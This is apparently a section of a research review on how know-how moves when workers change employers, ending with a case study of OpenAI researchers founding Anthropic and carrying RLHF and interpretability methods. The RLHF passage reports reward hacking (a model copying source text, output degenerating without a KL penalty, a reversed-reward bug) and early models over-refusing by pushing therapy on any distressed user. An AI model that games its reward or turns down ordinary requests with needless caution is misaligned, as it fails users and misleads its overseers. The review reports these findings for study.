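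This makes it much harder to count a move as a transfer. Older research tended to assume that if the hiring firm used the knowledge, the firm had learned it. By these figures, that assumption is wrong nearly half the time. An organisation can appear for years to have acquired a skill when one employee is supplying much of it. Likewise, if a recruit's name is on all of a safety institute's papers in a new area, the papers are weak evidence that anyone else there could have written them.

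The split is only a rough measure of who learned what. Singh and Agrawal counted a citation as the recruit's own whenever the recruit was among the inventors, even if several colleagues had worked on the same patent. Those colleagues may have learned a lot. People can also learn a way of working from a recruit without citing the recruit's inventions, as the Glasgow physicists did when they learned to grease a thread. The split could also overstate what colleagues learned, since an examiner may have added a citation to a patent that the colleague had never read.

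It may also be sensible for a firm not to spread a recruit's knowledge. Teaching takes time that the recruit could spend inventing, and colleagues have their own work. Singh and Agrawal advise managers to step in only if they have reason to think that their staff share less than would be good for the firm. A company that can tolerate the risk of depending on one inventor might reasonably do so. That risk is greater when the recruit's skill is a safeguard, because the firm still needs it after the recruit leaves.

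### Absorptive capacity

Whether colleagues learn from a recruit depends partly on the firm's absorptive capacity, which is its ability to recognise, take in and use outside knowledge. Cohen and Levinthal argued in 1990 that people do this more easily if they have already worked on something related. A firm's own research therefore produces discoveries and also helps its staff understand discoveries made elsewhere.

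Samsung began with little of this capacity and made up for it by hiring experienced engineers while investing heavily in its own research. The recruits could explain the licensed designs to Samsung's researchers in Korea, who soon numbered in the hundreds.

A Swedish study, *Productivity effects of knowledge transfers through inter-firm labour mobility*, compared firms that had recruited from knowledge-intensive firms with similar firms that had not. The recruiting firms changed in both employment and productivity, but a firm appeared to need a certain level of knowledge already before the recruits made it more productive. The recruits' own education, occupation and experience made little difference to the size of the effect.

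The Swedish study's result need not conflict with the finding that more knowledge moves when the engineer's expertise is far from the firm's, because the two studies measured different things. Song and colleagues measured whether engineers kept drawing on their former employers' work, which an engineer can do even if nobody else at the new firm understands it. The Swedish study measured whether the whole firm became more productive. An organisation may gain the most new knowledge from a recruit whose field it knows nothing about, but that knowledge may also be the hardest to pass on.

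A recruit may also improve the firm's ability to absorb outside knowledge. In Singh and Agrawal's second sample, hiring firms also cited the control patents more after the move, and some of those extra citations came from the recruits. Singh and Agrawal suggest, cautiously, that the recruit may have helped the firm understand the whole field. A more mundane explanation is that the firm had already decided to enter the field and hired the recruit for that reason. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

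### Who pays and who gains

Arrow worried that firms would spend too little on knowledge that their employees could take elsewhere. Employees may bear some of the cost instead. *Is Mobility of Technical Personnel a Source of R&D Spillovers?* (Møen, 2005) found that technical staff in research-intensive Norwegian firms accepted lower wages early in their careers and earned higher ones later. In effect, they paid for what they learned on the job, so an employer who loses them has already been partly compensated by years of lower wages. Møen concludes that the labour market corrects at least part of the problem.

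The receiving firms also gain, though not by much. In *Productivity Spillovers across Firms through Worker Mobility*, Stoyanov and Zubanov (2012) used records that link Danish manufacturing firms to their workers. Firms that hired from more productive firms became more productive a year later, by the equivalent of 0.35% a year for the average firm. The gains lasted for several years and were larger when the new workers had more education, skill and time in their previous jobs.

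Their later paper, *The distribution of the gains from spillovers through worker mobility* (2014), estimates the total gain in output at only 0.1% a year. About two thirds of that gain went to the hiring firms as profit, and about a quarter went to their existing workers as higher wages. The workers who brought the knowledge got very little. An earlier version of the paper, *Money on the Table?*, estimates their share at 6% at most.

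Singh and Agrawal would have predicted a different result, because a recruit should be able to demand a large share of an idea's value if the firm can use it only while the recruit stays. The difference may be due to who was moving. The Danish figures cover manufacturing workers in general, and their new employers may not have known how much they knew. An inventor's patents are public, as are a well-known AI researcher's papers, which is one reason a few researchers can ask for enormous pay packages. The Danish workers' knowledge may also have spread quickly to colleagues, leaving the workers with little bargaining power. The rise in output doesn't show whether this happened, because it includes what the recruits produced themselves.

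Firms can gain from hiring but lose from departures. Dindaroğlu compared the market value of about 1,300 American manufacturers with the rate at which scientists and engineers changed jobs in their industry or state. A firm gained from this movement if other firms working on similar technology had a lot of knowledge it could draw on. For a firm with average access to such knowledge, each percentage-point increase in the state's rate of job-changing added up to 6.5% to market value through this channel. But the movement also reduced market value, presumably because the firm's own people and ideas were leaving, and this loss was larger in more competitive industries. For the average firm, the gain and the loss were about equal. To check that successful firms were not simply causing more job changes, Dindaroğlu used differences in how strictly states enforce noncompete clauses, among other things.

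The study found an average effect of zero, but firms surrounded by knowledgeable neighbours gained and isolated ones lost. It measured what investors thought a firm was worth, so it cannot show which knowledge moved or who used it.

When a researcher leaves an organisation, the remaining staff keep what they learned, and the researcher still has friends there. Corredoira and Rosenkopf (2010), in *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?*, found that semiconductor firms that lost employees became more likely to cite the patents of the firms that hired them, so knowledge also flowed back to the firms they had left. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Sampat studied elite life scientists who changed institutions. According to Dindaroğlu's summary, they found that scientists at the new location cited articles from the old one significantly more after the move, so the old location's work reached more readers.

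Both findings suggest that a move opens a channel between two organisations, much as former classmates helped each other with lasers ten years after studying together. That channel is likely to be narrower between AI companies that keep their methods secret. Neither finding means that the source organisation was better off, because citations measure the use of existing work, and the main loss may be the work the person would have done by staying.

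### AI workers from 2010 to 2022

No comparable study traces ideas through the moves of AI researchers. Li and colleagues come closest in scale. They identified AI positions by searching for 213 terms in the job titles and descriptions of about 535 million employment records from 58 countries. They then mapped the moves of AI workers between listed firms for each year from 2010 to 2022.

As the share of recruits going to the top tenth of firms grew, the Gini coefficient, another measure of concentration, rose from 0.602 to 0.785. It is 0 if every firm hires equally and close to 1 if a single firm does nearly all the hiring. Hiring of other workers was even more concentrated, at about 0.885, but had hardly changed. The leading AI recruiters changed over time, however. In the United States, 72.6% of the most central firms kept that position from one year to the next, compared with 90.5% in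 the network of other workers.

Li and colleagues call a firm "central" if it scores high on PageRank, a measure that Google's founders devised for ranking web pages. A firm scores well if it recruits from other firms that score well. After controlling for a firm's assets, cash and numbers of AI and other staff, an increase of one standard deviation in this score was associated with a market valuation about 2.3% higher the following year. Without those controls, the association was more than twice as large. The association with earnings was weaker and could be due to chance.

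They also compared firms whose rank had jumped sharply with similar firms whose rank had not. The first group was later worth about 10% more. But after the jump, these firms also employed more AI staff and their revenue grew, so the change in rank was part of a wider expansion.

The 2.3% may reflect the value of knowledge that recruits brought from leading firms, but Li and colleagues also give other possible explanations. Good engineers may prefer to join firms with good prospects, and investors like the same firms. A firm that can recruit from Google may also have a strong reputation, which investors would value even if the recruits had taught their colleagues nothing. Li and colleagues say that financial results do not directly capture the transfer of knowledge, and they suggest linking workers' past experience to later patents and products. That would bring research on AI closer to Singh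 and Agrawal's work on inventors, and it might also show that much of the apparent learning is the recruits continuing their own work.

The network is also hard to apply to safety know-how because it contains only listed companies and treats each subsidiary as part of its parent. Google DeepMind is counted as part of Alphabet, and government institutes, universities and nonprofit evaluators are missing. OpenAI and Anthropic were private throughout the period, so a safety researcher who left DeepMind for OpenAI would not appear in the data.

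## How much skill surgeons and stock analysts took with them

Patent citations can show that a firm used a recruit's ideas, but not that the recruit performed as well as before. Portability is the share of their performance that a person keeps after changing employers. Low portability limits what a hire can deliver, because employers usually choose people for results they achieved with another employer's staff and equipment.

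Huckman and Pisano (2003), in *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance*, divide performance into three parts. As a simple sum,

$$y = a + b + c.$$

Here $a$ is what the person would achieve anywhere, $b$ is what the organisation adds for anyone who works there, and $c$ is what this person can do only in this organisation, for instance because they know its equipment and staff. A person who moves keeps $a$, exchanges the old employer's $b$ for the new one's, and has to build up $c$ again, but the new employer has seen only the total of all three.

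### Surgeons who worked at several hospitals

Researchers usually measure how much skill people take with them by following them from one job to the next. But people also gain experience over that time, and some move because their work is going badly. *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (Huckman and Pisano, 2006) avoids these problems by studying heart surgeons who operated at more than one hospital during the same period. Most of the surgeons were contractors, while the anaesthetists, nurses and technicians typically worked for a single hospital. A surgeon might therefore operate with one team on Monday and another on Thursday, with the same training and experience on both days.

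Their 2003 working paper covers every patient who had coronary bypass surgery in Pennsylvania in 1994 and 1995. That came to more than 38,000 operations by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals. In an average quarter, about 30% of the surgeons used two or more hospitals. The outcome was whether the patient died in hospital. A state agency had used age, illness and other details to estimate each patient's risk of dying, so surgeons who took sicker patients would not look worse.

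One surgeon lost 0.7% of 143 patients at one hospital and 6.8% of 74 patients at another. Adjusting for risk lowered the second figure to 3.6%, still five times the first. But Huckman and Pisano chose this surgeon for the contrast, and only about one patient died at the first hospital and five at the second, so chance could explain much of the difference. Patients at the second hospital may also have fared worse whoever operated on them.

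To separate these possibilities, they estimated the probability $P$ that a patient would die, using all the operations:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 H + \beta_2 E + \text{controls}.$$

$H$ is the number of bypasses the surgeon had performed at the same hospital in the previous quarter, and $E$ is the number performed elsewhere. The controls include the patient's condition and the recent death rates of both the surgeon and the hospital. If the benefit of practice carried over fully between hospitals, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ would be equal. The estimates were −0.0106 and −0.0003. Ten more operations at the same hospital were associated with about 10% lower odds of death, while ten more elsewhere were associated with a difference of about 0.3%, which is indistinguishable from zero. If practice did carry over fully, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time.

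This design is strong because a surgeon's general experience is the same at both hospitals, so it cannot explain why results differ between them. Huckman and Pisano also got a similar answer when they adjusted for fixed differences between hospitals. Two weaknesses of the working paper are that its regression adjusts for each surgeon's recent record instead of comparing surgeons only with themselves, and that most of its surgeons used a single hospital. Good results may also bring a surgeon more patients, though counting only the previous quarter's operations reduces this problem.

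Familiarity with the team is the obvious explanation, but a surgeon who brings a hospital a lot of business may also get its best nurses. When Huckman and Pisano added the surgeon's share of the hospital's bypass operations as a measure of influence, practice at that hospital still mattered, but the gap between its effect and that of practice elsewhere became less certain. In their 2006 article, they call the evidence for familiarity preliminary.

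The study measures the benefit of a few months' recent practice, which is small compared with that of years of training, so the results don't imply that surgeons lost their general skill when they operated at a different hospital. Huckman and Pisano calculated that moving all patients of surgeons who worked at several hospitals to each surgeon's main hospital would have prevented about 12 of the state's 598 deaths a year, or 2%.

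### Star analysts who changed banks

Stock analysts at investment banks study companies and advise large investors on which shares to buy. They seem able to work equally well for any employer. Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria (2004), in *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, point out that most of them lived around New York and kept the same industry and clients when they changed banks. Of the people they interviewed on Wall Street, 85% thought an analyst's performance did not depend on the employer. Groysberg and Nanda (2004), in *Can They Take it With Them?*, argue that if even these analysts' skills depend partly on the firm, the same is probably true in many other professions.

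The 2004 article followed 1,052 star analysts at 78 American banks from 1988 to 1996. Stars were analysts who appeared in the annual rankings of the magazine *Institutional Investor*, which asked money managers to score analysts on their earnings estimates, stock picks, service and other qualities. Fewer than 5% of analysts made the list. After a move, a star's performance fell by about 20% on average, and it had not recovered five years later.

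Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008), in *Can They Take It With Them?*, found that the fall depended on where the analyst went. The pattern fits the sum $a + b + c$ well. The shares of moves in this table come from the 2004 article, which treated the six largest banks as the better-resourced ones:

| New bank compared with the old | Share of moves | Performance after the move | What the sum would predict |
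|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 25% | Most pronounced fall | Loses $c$ and some of $b$ |
| Similar | 57% | Fell for two years | Loses $c$, then rebuilds it |
| Stronger | 18% | No significant fall | Loses $c$ but gains $b$ |

Analysts who moved to stronger banks did no better than before, even though they had more resources. Perhaps the extra resources only made up for what the analysts lost by leaving their old banks. One analyst who left Merrill Lynch for a smaller bank spent three days getting information that an assistant at Merrill could have found in under an hour.

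Analysts who moved alone had some of the largest falls in performance, while those who brought members of their team had no significant fall in either the short or the long run. This difference could overstate what the colleagues contributed, because analysts weren't assigned to the two groups at random, and a bank willing to hire a whole team may also have given the star more support.

The ranking is also an imperfect measure of skill. Clients vote for analysts they see and hear from, so an analyst who loses a large sales force could drop in the ranking while making equally good forecasts. Some stars may also have moved at their peak and would have declined anyway. Comparing them with stars who stayed does not fully correct for this, because those stars may not have been at their peak.

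*Hiring Stars and Their Colleagues* compares analysts hired to start a new activity with analysts hired to strengthen an existing one. The first group's performance fell in both the short and the long term, while the second group's fell only in the short term. Bringing colleagues along preserved some of the analysts' performance. A new safety team would have particular reason to worry about the first group's decline, because its founder has no established group to join and must build $b$ for everyone else while trying to recover $c$.

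### Whether the new colleagues gained

Groysberg and colleagues doubted in 2004 that a star whose own work suffers after a move can still teach other people something. They reported that a star's arrival often caused resentment and poor communication, and that the group's performance suffered for several years.

Do and Zhang found the opposite in *Peer Effects Among Financial Analysts*, which used a later and larger sample of almost 280,000 yearly records of analysts' forecasts for particular companies from 1994 to 2017. After a star arrived, the forecasts of analysts already at the firm became 5.6% more accurate, and their odds of becoming stars rose by 33%. The odds rose by 110% at firms with few stars and hardly changed at firms with many. A star's departure mostly had no significant effect, perhaps because the remaining analysts kept what they had learned.

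Something else, such as a better working culture, could have both attracted the star and improved everyone's forecasts. Do and Zhang therefore checked whether forecasts had already improved in the year before a star came, and found no significant improvement. The result also held when they used stars' past working relationships with the firm's staff to predict arrivals.

Their evidence on colleagues is better than the 2004 article's, since forecast errors do not depend on anyone's opinion of the analyst. It also means that know-how can spread even when performance is not fully portable, because a recruit may be less productive than before and still improve colleagues' work. An institution with few experts may gain the most from this, if it has enough absorptive capacity.

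### Skill that belongs to a team

Some of what a person loses by moving may be tied to a few close collaborators rather than to the organisation. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) estimated the value of such collaborations by studying those that ended because one inventor died. It matched 4,714 American inventors who died at 60 or younger with living inventors of the same age who had applied for the same number of patents, then compared what happened to the co-inventors of each group.

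Eight years after a co-inventor died, the survivors earned 4% less than they otherwise would have. Their patent count, weighted by how often later patents cited each one, was 15% lower. Most of the loss came from inventions the pair would have made together, although the survivors' other patents also declined.

A death could also harm survivors by disrupting the firm or cutting them off from a wider network. Jaravel and colleagues tested this by looking at the dead inventor's other coworkers and at people who had worked only with the co-inventors. Neither explanation accounted for the effect, which was larger when the pair had collaborated more closely. The value of the partnership also seemed to have built up over several projects, and not just to reflect a good match from the start.

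A death is more extreme than other departures because former colleagues can still talk after a move. Jaravel and colleagues found that valuable partnerships also existed between inventors at different firms. But a move between AI companies that keep their methods secret may end a partnership almost as completely as a death. The colleagues who stay behind then lose something too, even if the researcher who left does well.

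Employers seem willing to pay for teams that already work well together. *Hiring Molecules, Not Atoms*, a study of private-sector workers in Denmark, found that people who changed jobs together earned 5.5% more than people who moved separately. The premium was higher when their skills were related but not identical, and it was not limited to highly skilled jobs. Wages reflect what employers expected to gain, which may differ from what they gained. Still, the wage and analyst results together make it likely that people usually keep more of their performance when they move as a group than when they move separately, and that the organisation they leave loses correspondingly more.

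### What a safety researcher might leave behind

Nobody has measured how much of their skill AI safety researchers keep when they change employers, so these results apply to them only by analogy. A surgeon's knowledge of a particular hospital is probably most like a researcher's knowledge of a lab's internal training code. After two years, a researcher may know which settings make a run fail, which logs are misleading and which tests nobody trusts any more. Some of that will be useful elsewhere, but much of it concerns software that the next employer does not have.

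Computing power and access to unreleased models, by contrast, belong to $b$. A researcher who moves between two frontier labs replaces one supply with another, much like an analyst moving between similar banks. A researcher who leaves a lab for a safety institute or a nonprofit may lose most of both, and time in the new job will not restore them unless the institution buys computers or persuades a lab to grant access. OpenAI's staff needed the training outputs and their reward scores to trace the goblins to a reward. The same people working at an outside evaluator could have suspected the reward but been unable to check.

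They also needed one another. When one researcher had a hunch about two odd words, colleagues acted on it, though a newcomer might have had to argue for it. That kind of trust takes time to earn, and a recruit who brings two or three former colleagues starts with some of it.

If the analogy holds, a safety researcher who moves between similar labs should perform worse only temporarily, while one who moves to a poorly equipped institution could perform worse for years. The second move would not necessarily be a mistake, because someone working at four fifths of their former level may still know far more than anyone else there.

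There are good reasons to think the analogy is too pessimistic. Huckman and Pisano mention that experienced surgical teams can often work almost without speaking. A safety researcher, unlike a surgeon, can usually stop to read the documentation. Labs also change their tools quickly, so existing staff have to keep relearning them and a recruit may have less catching up to do. Some safety jobs also depend less on a team than others. According to *When Stars Migrate, Do They Still Perform Like Stars?*, retail stockbrokers are easier to hire from outside than salespeople who serve large institutions, because those salespeople more often work in teams. An evaluator who tests public models with free software may likewise depend less on a team than someone who helps to train a frontier model.

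AI coding agents could also shorten the time a recruit needs to learn a new codebase. Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, asked Microsoft developers in August 2026 what AI let them do at work that they could not do before. About 35% of the 331 developers whose answers were analysed mentioned faster understanding or learning. One reported being able to start on a new codebase within 30 minutes instead of days. These are self-reports, which can be wrong. In an earlier trial that the paper cites, developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. Those developers were working on their own code, however, so the trial is weak evidence about newcomers.

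Newcomers may benefit less from AI tools than people who already know the code. *LACY* (2026), a paper on introducing developers to unfamiliar software, cites a study in which experienced contributors using AI tools gave expert-level insights 70% of the time, against 48% for less experienced ones. The gap suggests that a recruit with a coding agent is still some way behind an experienced contributor. It doesn't show that AI helped the experienced contributors more, since they would probably have been ahead without it.

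Some of the Microsoft developers had also begun writing down their standards and project knowledge so that AI agents could follow them. If safety teams do the same, recruits could learn part of a team's judgement from its files in their first week. The files would stay with the employer when a researcher left, but the researcher would remember some of their contents.

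## The OpenAI staff who founded Anthropic in 2021

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI together, and Global News describes them as a breakaway group that promised to put more emphasis on safety. If the same holds for AI researchers as for stock analysts, leaving as a group probably helped them keep more of their skill than leaving one by one would have. One technique they knew, RLHF, is easier to trace between labs than most because its main papers list the authors' employers.

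### How RLHF works

RLHF suits goals that people can recognise but can't easily define. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used it to train a simulated robot to do a backflip. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picked the better clip in each pair. About an hour of this feedback was enough.

With a language model, people compare written responses to the same prompt. Developers use their choices to train a reward model, a second network that gives each response a score $r$. The training assumes that the probability of a person preferring response A to response B depends on the difference between the two scores:

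$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

The pairwise loss for each comparison is $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability the reward model gave to the person's actual choice. Suppose the model scores option A at 1.2 and option B at 0.2, which implies a 73% chance that the person prefers A. The loss is 0.31 if the person chooses A and 1.31 if they choose B, in which case training adjusts the scores more. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained their reward model this way on tens of thousands of comparisons between summaries.

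Developers then train the language model to write responses that get high scores, usually with an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation). But this invites reward hacking, because the reward model only imitates human judgement. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

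$$R = r - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\rho(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model gives it, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. If $\beta = 0.1$ and training has made a response 20 times as likely, the penalty is $0.1 \times \ln 20$, or about 0.3. When Ziegler and colleagues removed the penalty, the model wrote things like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The 2017 method had no such penalty. They took the idea from papers by Natasha Jaques and others, so part of RLHF came to OpenAI through published work.

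They also described a coding mistake that once reversed the reward but still kept the model close to natural language. The researchers had told the labellers, who compared responses, to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished.

Managing the labellers was a skill of its own. The 2019 instructions for summaries penalised inaccuracy but not copying, and the model learned to copy. On news articles, it took 98% of its sentences straight from the source. Labellers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones, probably because copied sentences are easy to check. Stiennon and colleagues responded by sending out comparisons in large batches, answering labellers' questions in a shared chat room and giving regular feedback. Labellers then agreed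 with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. Anyone can follow that routine from the paper, but knowing what to tell a labeller who keeps making odd choices probably takes practice.

### Where the authors of the 2019 paper went

Researchers at different AI labs first shared knowledge of RLHF by working together on the 2017 paper, without anyone changing employer. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei were at OpenAI, while Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg were at DeepMind. The remaining author, Tom Brown, gave only a personal email address.

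By 2019 Brown and all seven co-authors on the language-model paper were at OpenAI. Four later papers help to show where they went. The 2020 summarisation paper and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) came from OpenAI. The latter introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to do what users ask. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) and *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) came from Anthropic.

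| Author of the 2019 paper | Date of the author's last paper in this series | Employer at that date |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Ziegler | September 2020 | OpenAI |
| Nisan Stiennon | September 2020 | OpenAI |
| Jeffrey Wu | March 2022 | OpenAI |
| Tom Brown | April 2022 | Anthropic |
| Alec Radford | September 2020 | OpenAI |
| Dario Amodei | April 2022 | Anthropic |
| Paul Christiano | March 2022 | Alignment Research Center |
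| Geoffrey Irving | September 2019 | OpenAI (later DeepMind and UK AISI) |

Ouyang and colleagues say in a footnote that Christiano did his part of the work before leaving OpenAI for the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. They also note there that Amanda Askell had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. Ziegler, Stiennon and Radford were affiliated with OpenAI in 2020, but that does not show that they stayed.

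Only two of the eight are known from these papers to have joined Anthropic, and they were not the people most closely associated with the method. Ziegler and Stiennon shared first authorship of the 2019 paper, and Christiano led the team that wrote the 2020 one. None of those three co-wrote either Anthropic paper. Leike, who had been at DeepMind in 2017, was helping to lead OpenAI's alignment team by 2022 and joined Anthropic later.

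### What Anthropic's first papers added

Anthropic published its first paper in December 2021, within a year of its founding. In it, Askell and colleagues defined an aligned assistant as one that is helpful, honest and harmless. They found that they could get some of this behaviour just by showing a model 14 made-up conversations before each request. They also trained reward models, which they called preference models. They trained these first on public rankings, such as votes on Stack Exchange answers, which reduced the number of human comparisons the models needed. They did not yet use the preference models' scores to train a language model.

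Bai and colleagues did so in April 2022, at most 16 months after the company's founding and a month after the InstructGPT paper. They followed the outline that Stiennon and colleagues had published, including PPO and the penalty, though they set the penalty so low that they suspected it was unnecessary. They also used the preference model's score directly as the reward because earlier work had, although they wrote that there was "no good reason" to do so.

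The InstructGPT team was working on the same problem at about the same time, but the two projects differed in several ways:

| | Ouyang and colleagues (OpenAI) | Bai and colleagues (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest language model | 175 billion parameters | 52 billion parameters |
| Largest reward model | 6 billion parameters | 52 billion parameters |
| Preparation before RLHF | Training on example answers that people wrote | Training to act as if it had seen the made-up conversations |
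| Labellers | 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test | Crowdworkers, who mostly used their own idea of "helpful" and "harmful" |
| Training to resist harmful requests | No | Yes |
| New comparisons | Mostly from models that had not yet had RLHF | Roughly every week, from the latest RLHF models |

Anthropic's main addition was the training on harmful requests, which went wrong at first. Crowdworkers tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and then chose the worse of its two replies. Early models learned to give exaggerated answers to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any distress. Bai and colleagues concluded that the model had learned from their data what to avoid but not how to answer a harmful request well. They partly fixed the problem by using more prompts from ordinary helpful conversations. The InstructGPT project had no harmlessness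 training, so Anthropic probably learned this lesson from its own mistakes rather than from its founders' work there.

The source of the weekly updates is harder to identify. Bai and colleagues present them as one of the main differences from earlier work, but the 2019 paper had already recommended a very similar process of collecting a batch of comparisons, training the reward model and the language model, and then collecting another batch from the improved model. Amodei and Brown co-wrote that paper and could have brought the idea with them, but anyone else could have learned it by reading the paper.

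Ideas also went from Anthropic back to OpenAI. Three months after Anthropic's first paper, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used "helpful, honest, and harmless" to describe their goal and credited Askell and colleagues for the phrase. People have since moved from Anthropic to OpenAI too, including the safety researcher Dylan Scandinaro, who left in February 2026 to become OpenAI's Head of Preparedness, according to VKTR.

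### Whether the papers would have been enough

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that they did not have much experience of applying reinforcement learning to large generative models. They knew that experienced practitioners use many "tweaks and tricks" to keep training stable, and they had run into stability problems themselves. Perhaps Brown and Amodei had never learned those tricks, since other people had done most of the hands-on work. Or the tricks may not have carried over to larger models. Anthropic's largest model was nearly 70 times the size of the main model in the 2019 paper, which had 774 million parameters.

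The evidence is clearer on the third question, whether anyone besides the movers came to use the knowledge. Anthropic's RLHF paper has 31 authors, of whom only Amodei, Brown and Askell had co-authored any of OpenAI's four papers on the method. Yuntao Bai ran most of the RLHF experiments, while Andy Jones and Kamal Ndousse built the training infrastructure and implemented PPO. Amodei led the effort to build and test that infrastructure. This looks much more like an organisation learning something than the typical case in the patent studies does. It doesn't prove that the founders taught the others, because Bai, Jones and Ndousse may already have known a good deal about reinforcement learning when they arrived.

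They may instead have learned RLHF from published work. By the time Anthropic opened, OpenAI had published the loss function, the penalty, many of the training settings and more than 64,000 comparisons of summaries. Anthropic used that dataset in both of its papers. Other groups also worked from publications. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for reinforcement learning from preferences, takes its reward model from the equations in the 2017 paper. DeepMind also adopted RLHF for language models, but this is weak evidence about whether papers alone are enough, because three of its researchers had co-written the 2017 paper and Irving joined it after leaving OpenAI.

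The papers left out some details. The code that OpenAI released in 2019 worked only with a small model and with comparisons collected in advance, and the 2020 release let people run the summarisation model but not repeat its training. Huang and colleagues did not publish their list of missing details until 2024. Bai and colleagues had meanwhile written down a few such details of their own. They put a special marker at the end of each sample and took the reward model's score there, for example, which seemed to improve the model's accuracy.

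The method was easier to learn than the four years between the summarisation paper and that list suggest, because other people had been using it for some time. It was also getting easier. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) calls RLHF "complex and often unstable" and offers a recipe for training the language model directly on people's comparisons, with no separate reward model, no sampling of responses during training and little tuning. Someone using this recipe could have done without many of the tricks that a person with PPO experience might have brought. Collins had expected sapphire measurements to get easier in much the same way.

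Anthropic's staff could also ask their old colleagues for advice. Bai and colleagues thank Leike, Wu and Jacob Hilton, all then at OpenAI, and Christiano for comments on a draft. Askell and colleagues thank three of the same people. Such comments could catch a bad assumption, though they convey less than a week in someone's laboratory would. They also show that the two companies' researchers were still willing to read each other's unpublished work more than a year after the split.

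Bai and colleagues argued against relying on staff to carry this knowledge. They warned that it would be almost impossible to build a community able to test safety claims if knowledge of alignment stayed "siloed within many independent organizations". They thought sharing data was the easiest remedy, released their comparison data on helpfulness, and complained that few other alignment researchers did the same.

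Similar products are weak evidence that know-how moved. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) recalls a stranger asking why OpenAI and Anthropic had both given their assistants the character of "a traumatized bureaucrat". He decided that corporate customers wanted that character. His explanation is only an impression, since he was in a junior role from October 2022 to May 2023 and wrote from memory, but it would explain the resemblance even if nobody had ever moved between the two companies.

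The papers were probably enough to teach Anthropic RLHF. The founders may have saved it some time by knowing that RLHF worked on language models and was worth a large effort, and they could recognise some of its failures. This was a real advantage, but smaller than the company's history might suggest. By the end of 2022, Anthropic was building on its own experience. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes a method that replaces people's judgements of harmfulness with feedback from an AI, and it starts from models that Anthropic had trained with the RLHF process in its own earlier paper.

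### Chris Olah and interpretability

Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a neural network. Chris Olah worked on it at Google and then at OpenAI before he helped found Anthropic. In 2020 his team at OpenAI described "circuits" in a network that classifies images. These are small groups of connected neurons that detect things such as a curve or a dog's head. In December 2021 he and his colleagues at Anthropic published a mathematical account of circuits in small language models.

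This case depends more on one person than the RLHF case does. Olah's research programme moved with him and expanded to a new kind of network within a year. Other Anthropic staff also learned to do the work, and Nelson Elhage, not Olah, was the first author of the 2021 paper. Neel Nanda, a co-author, later led interpretability research at Google DeepMind, so some of what Olah taught at Anthropic probably reached a third company through Nanda.

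Much of this know-how could have spread through publication, however. Olah's teams wrote long, heavily illustrated explanations for people who wanted to repeat the work, and researchers who had never met him took up the subject. But they could not learn from an article which of their own unfinished results he thought deserved another month of work. Nobody has tested how much difference that made.

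### The knowledge of scaling that came with them

Some critics object that the founders also knew how to make AI more capable, and that they sped up the race between labs by taking this knowledge to a new company. The founders certainly had this knowledge. Brown was the lead author of the paper on GPT-3, and Jared Kaplan, who led both of Anthropic's early projects, was the lead author of work on scaling laws, which predict how language models improve as they grow. Askell and colleagues trained their models in much the same way as GPT-3 and used Kaplan's results to choose the shape of the networks. Very few organisations could have trained a model with 52 billion parameters in 2021, so experience of doing so was probably more valuable to bring from OpenAI than experience of RLHF, which was already well described in print.

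It would also be hard to hire someone for the safety knowledge alone, because a company that learns to make its assistant less harmful has usually also learned to make a better product. Ziegler and colleagues presented RLHF as important for both capability and safety. Bai and colleagues found that RLHF improved the programming ability of models already trained on code, and pointed out that aligned models would be easier to use and deploy.

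Askell and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They acknowledged that their comparisons of how methods scale could help people improve AI "without regard for safety", but replied that making AI systems safer requires understanding how and why they work. Bai and colleagues gave a more specific reason for working with large models. RLHF made their small models worse at many other tasks, an effect that researchers call an alignment tax, but their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters generally got better. Someone who had studied only small models would have wrongly concluded that safety training also damages the performance of the larger models that companies wanted to sell.

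That is a good argument for giving safety researchers access to large models, but a weaker one for starting another company to build them, since the founders already had such access at OpenAI. The case for the company rests on who should develop the most advanced AI. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes Anthropic's founding premise as the belief that the world would be better off if the people developing advanced AI understood its risks and would make sacrifices to avoid them.

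Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, led an internal research infrastructure team, and quit in the summer of 2026. In a letter posted on November 26, Zarkesh accepts that the premise was sincere but argues that it makes almost any acceleration easy to justify, because if Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, keeping it ahead seems altruistic. By Zarkesh's account, the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without advancing it, and eventually came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. Zarkesh now thinks that Anthropic has significantly accelerated the race, both by advancing the frontier and by putting pressure on OpenAI and Google.

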